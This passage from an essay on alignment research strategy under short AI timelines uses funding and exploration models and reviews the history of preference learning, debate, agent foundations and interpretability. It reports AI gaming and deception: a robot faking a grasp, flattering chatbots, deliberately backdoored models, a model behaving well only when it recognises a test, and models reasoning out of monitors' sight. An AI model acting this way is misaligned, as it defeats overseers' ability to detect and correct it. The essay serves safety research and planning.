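The funder must also be willing to stop after the first stage. A funder that always pays for the second stage, because it has already paid for the first and likes the people, gets the same 2 units as one that commits to everything on the first day. Money the funder does not commit stays in its reserves and can pay for something else.

### Making the option last longer

People can try to delay the deadline instead of choosing projects to suit it. Slowing AI development gives them longer to decide whether to pursue slow research.

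If a campaign raised the chance of late arrival in the original example from 40% to 50%, the staged programme would be worth 9 units instead of 6.8. Each percentage point adds 0.22 units, so the campaign would have to raise the chance by about nine points for this programme alone to justify spending 2 units on it, which is a lot to expect. But a delay helps everybody's slow research at once, so with a hundred such programmes, less than a tenth of a point would be enough.

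The same reasoning applies to people. If 1,000 researchers work on alignment, delaying transformative AI by nine hours adds as much total working time as one more researcher would in a year. A delay also adds serial time, which more researchers cannot. But this comparison makes campaigning for a delay look better than it is, because a new researcher's year of work is fairly certain, while most campaigners will not delay AI by even an hour, and some may speed it up by making the cause look foolish.

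In *How should we split focus between aligning AI vs. slowing it down?*, Herd and cousin_it (2026) debated this question on the forum LessWrong on 28 November. They exchanged statements in private and revised them until both were satisfied, and their positions moved much closer together. cousin_it thinks that activism to slow AI gets too little support, partly because AI companies move faster than society can respond. Herd thinks the answer varies too much between projects for a general argument to settle it. Both end up wanting work on alignment and on slowing AI.

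The arithmetic would suggest doing both kinds of work, because each makes the other more valuable. It doesn't determine how to divide effort between them. That depends on how much a campaign can change the date, and there is hardly any evidence about this.

Herd and cousin_it also discuss how some alignment work might do harm by hiding signs of misalignment. If a company trains away the visible symptoms and leaves the cause, the public sees fewer alarming incidents and has less reason to demand caution. In real-options terms, such work destroys information that people need before an irreversible decision. Herd's priority is to find out whether alignment results from today's models predict anything about superhuman ones. Either answer would help companies decide when to stop.

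In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, Carlsmith (2026) similarly describes safe development as depending on progress in safety, the ability to evaluate risk, and the ability to hold capabilities back when necessary. The programme example shows why restraint needs the other two. If nobody does safety research or measures the danger during a year's pause, people will face the same decision at the end of it with no new information.

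### Pauses as first stages

Arrow and Fisher's original argument applies quite directly to building superintelligence. If a misaligned system took over, nobody could undo it, whereas a society that delays can usually build the system later. The argument is weaker if a pause might also be irreversible. Grace (2026), in *Live disagreements with people around me*, thinks a pause in AI development is unlikely to last an extremely long time, because people would not forget about something so valuable. Even if Grace is right, people who might have benefited from advanced AI would go without it during the delay.

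The research a pause can make possible depends heavily on how long the pause lasts. *Against SURA* (Alexander, 2026) compares two plans. One is a global pause, ideally lasting decades, long enough for the mathematician to finish at an ordinary human pace. The other assumes the race continues. The most safety-minded companies would stop just short of superintelligence and use whatever lead they had, perhaps two months or six, for alignment research with their most advanced AI systems.

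AI systems working 20 times as fast as people would need 4.8 months for all four problems, so a six-month lead would be long enough and a two-month lead would not. A human theorist could do nothing useful in a few months, so the second plan depends on AI systems that are fast, trustworthy and good at theory. It also depends on companies having kept a lead they can use for this work.

Alexander wants people to work for the global pause and keep the backup plan ready, which in the language of this theory is an option. Alexander objects to "SURA" ("Stop Unilaterally + Raise Awareness"), the view that safety-minded companies should stop at once, whether or not their rivals do. Alexander argues that a company that did so would give up the backup plan for little or no increase in the chance of a global pause.

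Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, argues that a company's pause doesn't have to be permanent. The company could stop training more capable models, move the staff to alignment and products, and resume if no other company followed. It could also define the pause to suit its own teams, which is much easier than negotiating a common definition first.

Such a pause would work much like the first stage of a grant. The company would give up some of its lead to learn whether its rivals were willing to stop, which it couldn't find out by asking them. Both sides of this dispute can accept that reasoning and still disagree about how much of the lead the pause would use up. A one-month pause that got no response would leave a company that was six months ahead with five months for Alexander's backup plan, but it would use up half the lead of a company that was only two months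 ahead.

Irving doubts that companies would find it easier to promise a conditional pause than simply to pause. They would have to judge from ambiguous evidence whether their rivals had really slowed down, and he does not think companies tend to act on such evidence.

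## How much to explore when time is short

A funder usually has to pay for a new line of alignment research to find out whether it works, and that money could have gone to methods that are known to help. Mathematicians study this choice as the multi-armed bandit problem, named after a gambler facing a row of slot machines ("one-armed bandits"), each with its own unknown chance of paying out. Playing an unfamiliar machine teaches the gambler something about it but may mean missing a win on a better one. Exploring means trying options whose worth is unknown, and exploiting means using the option that now looks best.

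Information about a machine is useful only while the gambler has plays left, so exploring is worth less as the end approaches and nothing on the last play.

### Three rounds or four

Suppose an alignment team has a method that succeeds 60% of the time. It could also try a new method whose success rate is equally likely to be anything from 0% to 100%. The team uses one method per round and scores 1 for each success. The new method's expected success rate is 50%, so with one round left the team should use the known method.

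After *s* successes in *n* tries, the new method's expected success rate is (*s* + 1) ÷ (*n* + 2). One success raises it from 1/2 to 2/3, and a second raises it to 3/4. If the first try fails instead, the rate drops to 1/3.

With three rounds left, the known method yields 3 × 0.6 = 1.8. If the team starts with the untried method, it expects 0.5 from the first round, and then one of two things happens:

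- The method works, and the team uses it again. If it works a second time, the team stays with it, and otherwise goes back to the known method. The last two rounds are worth 2/3 + (2/3 × 3/4) + (1/3 × 0.6) = 1.367.
- The method fails, and the team uses the known method twice, for 1.2.

The total is 0.5 + 0.5 × 1.367 + 0.5 × 1.2 = 1.783, slightly less than 1.8.

With four rounds left, the known method yields 2.4. If the untried method works the first time, the second round is worth 2/3. There is then a 2/3 chance of a second success, which makes the last two rounds worth 1.5, and a 1/3 chance of a failure, after which the team uses the known method for two rounds worth 1.2. The three rounds after a first success are therefore worth 2/3 + 2/3 × 1.5 + 1/3 × 1.2 = 2.067. If the untried method fails the first time, the other three rounds are worth 1.8. Trying it first is worth 0.5 + 0.5 × 2.067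 + 0.5 × 1.8 = 2.433 in total, which is more than 2.4, so the team should now start by exploring.

The same calculation shows how good the known method must be to match starting with the untried one.

| Rounds left | Success rate the known method needs |
|---|---|
| 1 | 50% |
| 2 | 56% |
| 3 | 59% |
| 4 | 62% |
| 5 | 64% |
| 10 | 70% |

A team whose known method is near the threshold loses little by choosing the wrong plan, since the two plans differ by less than 0.04 in both examples. The number of rounds matters more when the known method is far above or below the threshold.

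### An unknown number of rounds

An alignment team can't know how many rounds of research it has left. But if the chance of transformative AI arriving is the same each year, given that it hasn't arrived already, the problem of how much to explore has a solution, which the mathematician John Gittins developed in the 1970s. Drug companies have used his method to plan their research.

The Gittins index of an option is the success rate that an alternative with a known rate would need to be an equally good first choice. The planner calculates each option's index from that option's record alone and always uses the option with the highest index. The method works when each round counts for a fixed fraction of the round before. A constant hazard of AI arriving has this effect, because a result next year counts only if AI has not arrived by then.

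If a field runs one round a year and an untried method's success rate is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100%, the method's index is about 0.64 at a hazard of 20% a year and about 0.77 at a hazard of 20% within five years. A field whose best method works 70% of the time should therefore keep using it under the first forecast and try something new under the second, while a field whose best method works 60% of the time should try something new under both.

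### How people and organisations explore

Wilson and colleagues (2014), in *Humans Use Directed and Random Exploration to Solve the Explore–Exploit Dilemma*, tested whether people take account of how many choices they have left. In their Horizon Task, participants choose between two slot machines with different average payoffs. The experimenters dictate the first four plays of each game, and the participant then makes either one free choice or six. According to *Temporal discounting correlates with directed exploration but not with random exploration*, which uses the same task, each machine's payoffs vary around its average with a standard deviation of 8 points, so a few plays give only a rough idea of which machine is better.

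*A causal role for right frontopolar cortex* defines two kinds of exploration that the dictated plays make it possible to measure. In some games, participants see one play of one machine and three of the other. Directed exploration is how much more often they pick the less familiar machine when more choices remain. In other games, they see two plays of each machine, and random exploration is how much more often they pick the one with the lower average when more choices remain. Both measures compare each person's long games with their short ones, which *The effect of atomoxetine on random and directed exploration in humans* points out controls for how much individuals like or dislike ambiguity.

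Wilson and colleagues found more of both directed and random exploration when people had six choices to make. People therefore explore more when the horizon is longer, as the theory recommends, at least when they are told how long it is. In the temporal discounting experiment, people who valued future rewards less also did less directed exploration, but the experiment found no such link for random exploration. If that carries over to research, people who expect AI soon may stop deliberately seeking out unfamiliar approaches, while still trying a few by chance. This is weak evidence about careers, though, because the games lasted under a minute.

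James March described a further problem for organisations in *Exploration and Exploitation in Organizational Learning* (1991). Exploitation brings more certain and earlier rewards, so an organisation that learns from its results tends to exploit more and more. March simulated an organisation whose members learned from its official beliefs, while those beliefs slowly changed to match the members who knew most. The organisation ended up knowing more when members learned slowly, because fast learners all came to agree before it had absorbed their best ideas. A moderate supply of newcomers who had not yet learned the official beliefs also helped.

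Quick learning still brought faster gains at first. An alignment field with one or two rounds left might be right to train newcomers in its established methods, but with ten rounds left, doing so would sacrifice some of the variety that newcomers bring.

### Rounds instead of years

A deadline three years away can leave time for one attempt or for thousands, depending on how long each attempt takes. The mathematician could finish only one two-year problem in that time, while the AI agents in Chen and colleagues' experiment made about 150 attempts at each fault in two days.

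The Gittins index of an untried method rises as rounds get shorter. At a hazard of 20% a year, the index is about 0.59 for two-year rounds, 0.64 for one-year rounds and 0.75 for three-month rounds. A team with a known method that works 60% of the time should therefore keep using it if rounds last two years, but try the new one if they last one year.

AI shortens some rounds of research more than others. Dan Braun, an interpretability researcher, once estimated that better tools alone could make his research three to five times as fast. At the time he was running many small variations on toy models, with experiments that took less than an hour and fairly clear measures of success. After his team moved to real models, experiments took more than three hours, the results were less clear, and more of the work was deciding what to try. He then thought six to 12 months of progress in tools might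 make the work only 1.5 to 2 times as fast.

Faster research may also bring the deadline closer. If rounds shrink from a year to three months while the yearly hazard rises from 20% to 59%, the chance of getting through each round is still 80%, and the index is still 0.64. Teams that accept the highest of the November hazards, about 60% a year, therefore have no more reason to explore after a fourfold speed-up than they had with year-long rounds and a 20% hazard. They have more reason only if their own research speeds up enough to more than offset the higher hazard.

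### Many teams at once

A gambler choosing among slot machines can play only one at a time, but a research field can have some teams explore while others exploit known approaches. Exploration therefore stays worthwhile much closer to the deadline for the field than it does for the gambler.

Suppose ten teams share their results and have three rounds left. If all ten use the 60% method throughout, they expect 18 successes. If one team tries the new method in the first round, the field loses 0.1 successes on average in that round. But the new method has an even chance of working, in which case all ten teams can adopt it at an expected success rate of 2/3. The expected total is then at least 5.9 + 0.5 × 13.33 + 0.5 × 12 = 18.57. Because all ten teams can use what one team learns, having one team explore is worthwhile even with two rounds left (12.23 expected successes against 12), whereas a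 team on its own needed four.

Sending every team to explore would be a mistake, because most of the benefit comes from the first few. If all ten teams tried the new method in the first round, the field would learn its success rate quite accurately, but would expect only about 18.4 successes.

The economist Richard Nelson made a more general case in *Uncertainty, Learning, and the Economics of Parallel Research and Development Efforts* (1961). Developers often can't tell in advance which of several designs will be best, but early development is cheap and they learn a lot from it. So it can make sense to start several designs at once and drop most of them before the expensive stage. The argument is strongest when the first stage is cheap compared with the rest and when a late result would be costly.

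Some alignment theory fits this model better than the mathematician's programme. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit, wants to predict a neural network's behaviour by analysing its internal workings rather than running it on many examples. It aims to estimate the chance of a disaster too rare to appear in testing. Winer (2026), in *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, calls part of this work "extremely parallelizable". ARC already has a method that estimates the average output of a simple kind of network more efficiently than sampling does. One academic could extend it to transformers, another to Turing machines (abstract models of computers) and a third to a problem in condensed matter physics. ARC still learns something important from each new case.

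ARC also needs, among other things, a precise definition of good behaviour and a way to handle the messy inputs that people give real chatbots. Extra teams can work on these at the same time, but the estimates will not make a real model safer until somebody combines all the parts.

### Which project to try first

A funder who can pay for only one project at a time has to decide what order to fund them in. Martin Weitzman solved a version of this problem in *Optimal Search for the Best Alternative* (1979). In his version, each project costs something to investigate and has an uncertain payoff, and the searcher uses only the best result.

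Weitzman gave each project a reservation value, which is the guaranteed payoff that would make the searcher indifferent about investigating it:

**cost of investigating = average amount by which the payoff exceeds the reservation value, counting any shortfall as zero**

This formula applies to projects that produce results quickly. Weitzman's full version also accounts for delay. The searcher starts with the project that has the highest reservation value and stops when the best result so far exceeds every remaining reservation value.

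Suppose two projects each cost 10. The safe one yields 60 or 100 with equal probability, and the risky one yields 250 one time in five and otherwise nothing. The safe project has the higher expected gain, 70 against 40, but the searcher should try the risky one first because it has the higher reservation value. The risky project's reservation value is 200, because 0.2 × (250 − 200) = 10, and the safe project's is 80, because 0.5 × (100 − 80) = 10. If the risky project succeeds, the safe one is unnecessary, and if it fails, the searcher can still try the safe one.

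That last assumption may be false if AI is close. The table shows the expected gain when each project takes a year and AI may arrive before the second can start.

| Plan | No deadline | 20% within five years | 20% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risky project first | 96 | 93.6 | 84.8 |
| Safe project first | 94 | 93.0 | 89.2 |
| Both at once | 94 | 94 | 94 |

With no deadline, it is best to start with the risky project, because doing so sometimes saves the cost of the safe one. At the higher hazard, a funder who must choose an order should start with the safe project, because it might be the only one anybody finishes. At both hazards, running the two projects at the same time is better than either order. A deadline is therefore a reason to fund the monitoring tool and a first test of the theory together, even if one turns out to be unnecessary.

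### Methods that stop working

In the standard bandit problem, a slot machine's chance of paying out never changes. An alignment method's success rate can change, because researchers keep applying the method to new models. If the 60% method has a one-in-four chance of failing completely on the next generation of models, its expected success rate on them is 45%. The untried method, at 50%, would then be the better choice even in the last round, provided the new models did not also make it less likely to work.

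Paul Christiano uses a similar argument in *Returning to ARC* (2026) to explain why he has come back to lead the organisation. He thinks there is a 20–30% chance that existing alignment and control methods will break down before AI becomes broadly superhuman. He divides most current research into work on how training shapes models' behaviour, work on preventing harmful actions, and work on detecting misalignment. He thinks the methods within each of the first two groups are likely to fail together. For example, if sufficiently capable models always learn to do whatever training rewards, no adjustment to the training process will fix them. And if people can no longer recognise a malicious action even when somebody points it out, most forms of monitoring will fail. Detection would still reveal the problem but might not provide a way to solve it.

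Ten teams using ten methods that share the same assumptions may be exploring less than they appear to be. A funder who wants protection in case those assumptions fail needs at least one approach that depends on different ones.

New models can make exploratory results obsolete, as well as finished tools. Christiano expects the changes between now and broadly superhuman AI to be no bigger than those of the past ten years, and he thinks his 2016 description of future AI fits the systems of 2026 well. If he is right, theory about neural networks in general should stay relevant. A funder who expects a new kind of AI should put less value on exploration that applies only to current designs.

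### When only the best result counts

In the bandit examples, successes add up, as they do when a company fixes one fault after another. But if the field needs one method that can align a superhuman system, nine mediocre methods may add little to one good one, so teams should take more risks.

March's 1991 paper explains why with a second model. When many organisations compete to finish first, the winner is usually one with an exceptional result, so an organisation that becomes more reliable and slightly better on average may become less likely to win. Alignment teams are not rivals in this sense, but a field that will use only the best of their methods benefits from variety in the same way.

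Suppose ten teams can each choose a reliable method worth 60 or a risky one that has a 10% chance of being worth 100 and is otherwise worth 20. The risky method is worth only 28 on average, so if results add up, every team should choose the reliable one. If only the best result counts and the risky attempts are independent, ten risky teams yield an expected best result of about 72, compared with 60 for ten reliable teams. Nine risky teams and one reliable team yield about 84, because the best result is still 60 if every risky attempt fails.

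The benefit of trying many approaches depends largely on how independent they are. Ten independent attempts with a 10% chance each have a 65% chance of producing at least one success, but if all ten succeed or fail together because they depend on the same assumption, the chance is still 10%.

Christiano describes ARC as a bet of roughly this kind. He gives it about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers obsolete. Including smaller benefits, he expects its work over the next few years to reduce the chance of an AI takeover by a couple of per cent in relative terms, for example from 20% to 19.6%. The plan assumes that everything a neural network does has an explanation, which he thinks is very likely. It also assumes that computers can find these explanations about as easily as training finds the behaviour, which he thinks is less than 50% likely.

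He also thinks that if ARC fails, there is a significant chance that it will find out within six to 12 months. That would make the bet much better suited to a short deadline than a project with the same 10% chance that needed five years to show whether it was working. He runs the project, and nobody else has tested his estimates.

The value of safety work does not always depend on the best result. In Hobbhahn's plan, which combines several imperfect safeguards, a dependable extra monitor can be more useful than a tiny chance of a perfect one. The case for risky projects is strongest for the problem Christiano worries about, where all the ordinary safeguards fail at once.

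### The field's present bets

Fellowship programmes offer one view of what the field is exploring, because they decide what many new researchers work on first. In a December 2026 survey, *AI safety research landscape through the lens of fellowships*, Garg collected projects and mentor streams (groups that work under one mentor) from MATS, SPAR, Pivotal and AI Safety Camp. Garg labelled each project by research theme and treats the projects as bets on how to train the next generation.

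A list of themes can make the field look more varied than it is. Projects on training, monitoring and testing would count as three themes, but by Christiano's argument they could all fail in the same future. Two interpretability projects may differ more from each other than from work on other themes, since one might apply an established technique to a new model while the other looks for a new way to explain networks. To measure exploration, a survey would also have to record what each project assumes and how soon its supporters would know if it had failed.

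Funding may be a poor guide too. *A Genealogy of AI Safety*, a 2026 history of 18 research directions since 2005, found that funding and researchers' attention rarely rise and fall together, and one often follows the other by years. If there is time for four one-year rounds, a two-year lag takes up half of them.

Dan Braun and Buck Shlegeris, who leads Redwood Research, argued in May 2026 over whether researchers should take bigger risks. In *Dan Braun's Shortform*, Braun (2026) wished that the typical AI safety researcher were much more ambitious and thanked people whose ambitious projects had not worked out. He believed that jobs and funding push researchers toward less ambitious work.

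Shlegeris judged a research direction more by whether it had been worth trying, given what people knew at the time, than by whether it was ambitious. He was glad ARC had done its work. He thought interpretability had probably been quite bad for the field overall, because of what its researchers could have done instead. He also thought its ambitious spirit had made the research worse. He wished people had described their progress more carefully, or had sooner adopted the practical approach that Nanda, Engels and colleagues at Google DeepMind announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025).

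In his replies, Braun accepted that narrow projects can be very valuable, and encouraged new researchers in particular to do them. He suspected that he and Shlegeris disagreed about the average value of more ambitious work. His promising examples of such work included some interpretability, the theory of deep learning, agent foundations and Steven Byrnes's research on AI that works like a brain. Braun guessed that Byrnes could earn more than ten times as much by doing less ambitious safety research at an AI company.

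The example of the ten teams helps to separate whether an approach is worth trying from how many people should try it, which the exchange treated as one question. It can be right for one team to try an unlikely approach and wrong for half the field to follow before that team has a result. Shlegeris's complaint about interpretability is mostly about how many people worked on it, so it is compatible with Braun's wish for a wider range of ambitious projects. They would still disagree about any particular direction, and the theory can't resolve that because the answer depends on each approach's chance of success.

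Braun thinks funders find ambitious proposals hard to judge because most lack good short-term milestones, though he believes Coefficient Giving is trying to overcome this. Lacking milestones is also a disadvantage when time is short, because other teams can't decide whether to adopt or abandon an approach until they know how well it is working. Funders could look first for ambitious projects that can fail quickly, as ARC's leader says his can. For other ambitious projects, they could fund work that shortens the first round, such as the mathematician's early test of the central assumption.

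## How long alignment research has taken to pay off

The calculations so far have assumed that the monitoring tool would take one year to become useful and the theory five to ten. Past alignment research provides evidence about such figures and about two disputed claims. Greenblatt and others who favour near-term work expect much of it to carry over to later systems, while supporters of long projects believe nobody can rush these projects at the end.

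| Line of research | Starting point | Later milestone | Time between |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning from human preferences | Paper, June 2017 | Standard in OpenAI's commercial models, January 2022 | 4.6 years |
| Debate | Paper, May 2018 | Main flaw still an open problem, 2026 | 8 years |
| Agent foundations | Research agenda, December 2014 | Its main sponsor puts policy ahead of research, January 2024 | 9 years |
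| Mechanistic interpretability | Work on image models, about 2014 | Helps to audit a leading model before release, 2025 | About 11 years |

The table includes only lines of research that people still talk about. An idea that somebody tried for six months in 2018 and dropped has left little trace, so the table can't show how often or how quickly alignment research fails.

### Learning from human preferences

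In June 2017 Paul Christiano, Jan Leike and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind published a method for training an AI system towards a goal that nobody could write down as a formula. A person watches two short clips of the system's behaviour and picks the better one. A separate neural network learns to predict these choices, and the system trains to behave in ways that the network predicts the person will prefer. After about 900 comparisons, which took a person less than an hour, a simulated robot could do a backflip.

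The researchers hoped the method would eventually let powerful systems serve complicated human values, but its first big success was a more useful chatbot. OpenAI tried the method on its language model GPT-2 in 2019 and on summarising text in 2020. It made the resulting models the default for its customers in January 2022 and released ChatGPT that November. The method had carried over from Atari games and simulated robots to language models, which work very differently. That transfer is the best evidence for Greenblatt's side, although work that took 4.6 years to pay off is too slow to count as near-term.

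A flaw in the 2017 work also carried over to chatbots. A simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp an object instead learned to hover between the object and the camera, so that it only appeared to be grasping it. Chatbots trained on people's preferences tend to flatter their users for much the same reason, and Anthropic's AI agents were still trying to fix flattery, among other faults, in 2026.

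More money would probably have saved only part of the 4.6 years. The extra training for the largest of the 2022 models took less than 2% of the computing used to train GPT-3, the model it was built on, and about 40 contractors supplied the human judgments. Researchers spent much of that time waiting for a language model good enough to be worth training this way, and GPT-3 appeared only in mid-2020. If they needed GPT-3, more money could have shortened only the last 20 months.

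Building a useful assistant may not have required a model as large as GPT-3. People preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained with human feedback to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters. GPT-2, released in 2019, was slightly larger than the smaller model, so a determined team might have built a useful assistant sooner. That is easy to see in hindsight, but few people would have funded the attempt in 2019.

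### Debate and the supervision of stronger systems

Geoffrey Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed debate in May 2018 as a way for people to supervise systems more capable than themselves. In their first, very small experiment, a simple image classifier acted as judge and tried to identify a handwritten digit from six of its pixels. The judge was right 59.4% of the time when the pixels were random and 88.9% of the time when two debaters chose them, each to support a different answer.

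Language models couldn't yet argue usefully, so the next experiments needed human debaters, who were slow and expensive. In 2019 Irving and Amanda Askell asked social scientists to join the field. By the end of 2020 Barnes had found that a dishonest debater could hide a mistake inside a long argument. In 2022 Alicia Parrish and colleagues at New York University found that reading short debates did not help people answer hard questions about a text.

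Results improved once language models could do the debating. In 2024 Akbir Khan and colleagues had models argue about a story that the judge could not read. Human judges chose the right answer 88% of the time, compared with 60% without a debate. Later that year Zachary Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind also found a benefit when the judge lacked information that the debaters had. The results were mixed when the judge had all the information but was a weaker model than the debaters. People supervising a superhuman AI would often be in a similar position.

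More funding between 2018 and 2022 could have paid for more human debates, which might have exposed the hidden-mistake problem earlier, but AI debaters did not yet exist. The remaining difficulty is mathematical. In 2025, Irving and colleagues published a version of debate that avoids that problem if the answer doesn't depend on tiny differences in probability, but it isn't clear how often real arguments meet that condition.

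A related idea reached customers much faster. In December 2022 Anthropic published a method in which a model criticises and rewrites its own answers according to written principles, then supplies preference judgments that people would otherwise make. Anthropic used it to train Claude, which it released in March 2023. This was quick partly because researchers could reuse existing methods for learning from human preferences, so the three months between publication and release greatly understate how long the work took.

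### Agent foundations

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, was the main sponsor of agent foundations. Nate Soares and Benja Fallenstein set out its research agenda in December 2014 and compared the task to computer chess. In 1950 Claude Shannon described how a machine with unlimited computing power could play perfectly, and 47 years later Deep Blue beat the world champion. MIRI wanted a similarly clear account of an ideal agent before anyone built a powerful one.

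One problem on the agenda was how to assign sensible probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has proved or disproved. Scott Garrabrant and colleagues published an impressive answer, called logical induction, in September 2016, less than two years after the agenda. But when MIRI changed course, the agenda had not produced a method that AI companies used to make their models safer.

MIRI's funding grew during this period. Open Philanthropy gave it $500,000 in 2016 despite reviewers' doubts about the research. A year later, after an outside expert praised MIRI's work on logical induction, Open Philanthropy gave it $3.75 million over three years. MIRI had meanwhile started a second research programme, most of which it kept secret. In December 2020 it announced that the programme had largely failed. Five months later it received its largest donation yet, worth about $15.6 million.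 In January 2024 MIRI put policy and communications ahead of research because its leaders thought alignment research was very unlikely to succeed in time. Its agent foundations team left that year.

This record gives little reason to think a bigger budget would have changed the outcome. MIRI had trouble finding people who could do the work, and more money would solve that problem slowly if at all. *Short Timelines Don't Devalue Long Horizon Research* argues that the research could still pay off later if AI takes it over.

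MIRI also influenced alignment research in another way. In June 2019 Evan Hubinger and colleagues, including Garrabrant, described how training might produce a system that only pretends to share its trainers' goals. In January 2024 Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic published experiments on models they had deliberately trained to hide bad behaviour, and found that standard safety training did not reliably remove it. This gap was also 4.6 years, and these experiments too had to wait for capable language models. Whether agent foundations "paid off" depends on whether this work counts, and anyone deciding that today already knows which ideas became important.

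### Mechanistic interpretability

Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to explain what a neural network computes in terms of its parts. In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (April 2025), Amodei dates its early period to 2014–2020, when researchers studied image models. For instance, they found neurons that respond to cars and showed that these neurons detect wheels in the right place.

Only some of this carried over to language models. When Anthropic's founders turned to these in 2021, they found a few neurons with clear meanings, but most responded to a jumble of unrelated words and ideas. In *Interpretability Dreams*, Olah (2023) treated this jumble, known as superposition, as the obstacle to laying the foundations for everything else. Researchers then used sparse autoencoders to find more than 30 million concepts in one medium-sized model, though Amodei thought even a small model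 might contain a billion.

Amodei said he would bet strongly that interpretability would become an "MRI for AI", a reliable way to diagnose problems in very advanced models, within 5–10 years. He worried that this might be too late, because he thought extremely capable AI could arrive in 2026 or 2027. Anthropic's goal was for interpretability to reliably detect most model problems by 2027.

Less than eight months later, Google DeepMind's team announced that it had stopped trying to reverse-engineer whole networks. Nanda, Engels and colleagues explained that they had spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders, and had measured progress mainly by how accurately these could reconstruct a model's internal activity and how few parts they needed to do it. They now think relying on these measures was a serious tactical mistake, because nobody knew how small the reconstruction error had to be for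 the method to be useful. They learned more from practical tests. For example, they had expected classifiers built from these parts to cope better with unfamiliar data, but mostly they did not. The method was still good at finding things that nobody had thought to look for.

Nanda and colleagues now ask researchers to choose a task on today's models that would show real progress towards a safety goal, and to try the simplest methods first. They aim to learn within two weeks whether a research direction is working. Their main example comes from Anthropic's audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025. In the company's existing tests, the model's rate of misaligned behaviour had fallen to 0%, but the model had also become much better at recognising tests. When researchers subtracted the pattern of internal activity associated with recognising a test, the rate rose to about 8%. They had found the pattern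 with a fairly simple technique, and sparse autoencoders did no better.

#### The replies

Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, defended the original goal a few days later in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025). Gao compared practical methods to fixing software by changing settings until it works. Someone who doesn't know why a fix works can't tell when it will stop working, which matters if future AI is very different from today's.

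Gao also thought the field was making measurable progress. In 2022 researchers explained one simple behaviour with a circuit of more than two dozen attention heads (components that move information between words). Each head had 64 channels, so the circuit had over 1,500. By late 2025 Gao's team could explain behaviours of similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons, though in models it had trained to be easy to understand. Every existing method still scored zero on the strictest tests Gao could devise. One of his next goals was a fully understandable version of GPT-1, a 2018 model, so this work was more than seven years behind the leading systems.

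One commenter thought people could never completely understand a network, because they would have to rule out hidden structure anywhere in it. The commenter still wanted the research to continue, partly because it may transfer better to very different AI. Another supporter defined a "promising" project as one that could lead somewhere after ten years of effort, perhaps with a lot of AI labour.

*The pragmatic interpretability trap*, a 2026 critique, objects to the choice of tests. It argues that interpretability takes extra resources but must still compete with methods that ignore a model's insides, so the projects that survive are the ones that score well, whether or not anybody understands more. A commenter on DeepMind's post wrote that Newton and Darwin could not have predicted how their theories would be useful. Others replied that most progress comes from small improvements. Nanda and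 colleagues accept that some researchers should follow their curiosity, but think too many already do.

#### What more money bought

Introducing a 2025 interview with Nanda, Wiblin said this field had grown from a handful of researchers to hundreds in five years. Nanda had nevertheless concluded that its most ambitious version was probably dead. Much of the new effort went into sparse autoencoders before anybody had a good test of their usefulness, although a few early practical tests would have taken little effort. The added people therefore mostly sped up work in a direction that researchers later judged disappointing.

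Some of the benefit also fell outside safety. *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, an essay from Stanford, credits interpretability with better designs for language and image models. Companies still see commercial promise in the field. OpenAI discussed buying or working with the interpretability start-up Goodfire, according to The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye* (November 2026).

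Anthropic's interpretability team has moved in the same direction as DeepMind's. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that the team used to concentrate on fully understanding neural networks and now prefers work likely to help immediately or within six to 18 months. One reason for the change was that another safety method, reading what models write as they think, was becoming less reliable. The 2027 goal may still stand, since detecting problems doesn't require fully understanding the networks.

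### A useful method that began to expire

Monitoring a model's written reasoning takes few resources, and it needed no theory of how networks work. In July 2025, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues from several AI companies and institutes called it a "new and fragile opportunity" in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*. They recommended investing in it but warned that it might not last, and asked developers to consider how their decisions would affect it.

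The ability to oversee AI by reading its visible reasoning began to weaken within about a year of the 2025 warning. *Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, May 2026) drew on 25 expert interviews to describe how people might lose the ability to oversee AI. *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (Constantin, September 2026) reported safety researchers' concern that OpenAI's Astra did less of its reasoning in visible text. OpenAI's chief scientist had co-written the 2025 warning.

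AISI published its test results on 2 December. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, found that many of the properties that make it possible to monitor AI were weakening, some faster than they had expected. *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings from 凤凰网, explains that GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes, without writing out any reasoning. The previous best was about six minutes.

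The cause seems to be general progress, so developers may find it hard to avoid. In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, Wang, Low and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) found that models get better at reasoning without writing as they get better at predicting text, which is what their basic training teaches. The researchers expect written reasoning to become a worse guide to how models think as models become more intelligent.

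AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) still treats monitors as a core defence, but the funder's monitoring tool may stay useful for less than the four years assumed earlier. If it works for only two years after release, the chance that it is in use when transformative AI arrives falls from 0.47 to 0.29 at a hazard of 20% a year, and from 0.16 to 0.08 at the lower hazard.

Two parts of the near-term work should last longer. Companies that have set up monitoring have staff, software and procedures that a different monitor could use. Lindsey points out that methods for reading a model's internal activity have become more urgent because visible reasoning has declined. Those methods draw considerably on the long interpretability programme, which its leaders have partly abandoned. Nobody could have planned this use of interpretability in 2014, because the models it applies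 to did not exist.

A funder can ask what a near-term project assumes about future models. Learning from preferences depended on people being able to judge which behaviour was better, and for many tasks they still could after several changes in model design. Monitoring written reasoning depended on models continuing to reason in words, which they did only because it helped them perform tasks.

### The price of saving time

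Other fields have much longer records, though the results depend on what researchers count as the start. Despina Contopoulos-Ioannidis and colleagues reported in 2008 that medical treatments made famous by highly cited studies took a median of 24 years to get from first description to the famous result, and half took between 14 and 44 years. The economist Edwin Mansfield asked American companies in 1991 about products based on academic research, and found an average lag of about seven years between the research and the product. He counted only research from the previous 15 years, so he could not have found a lag longer than that.

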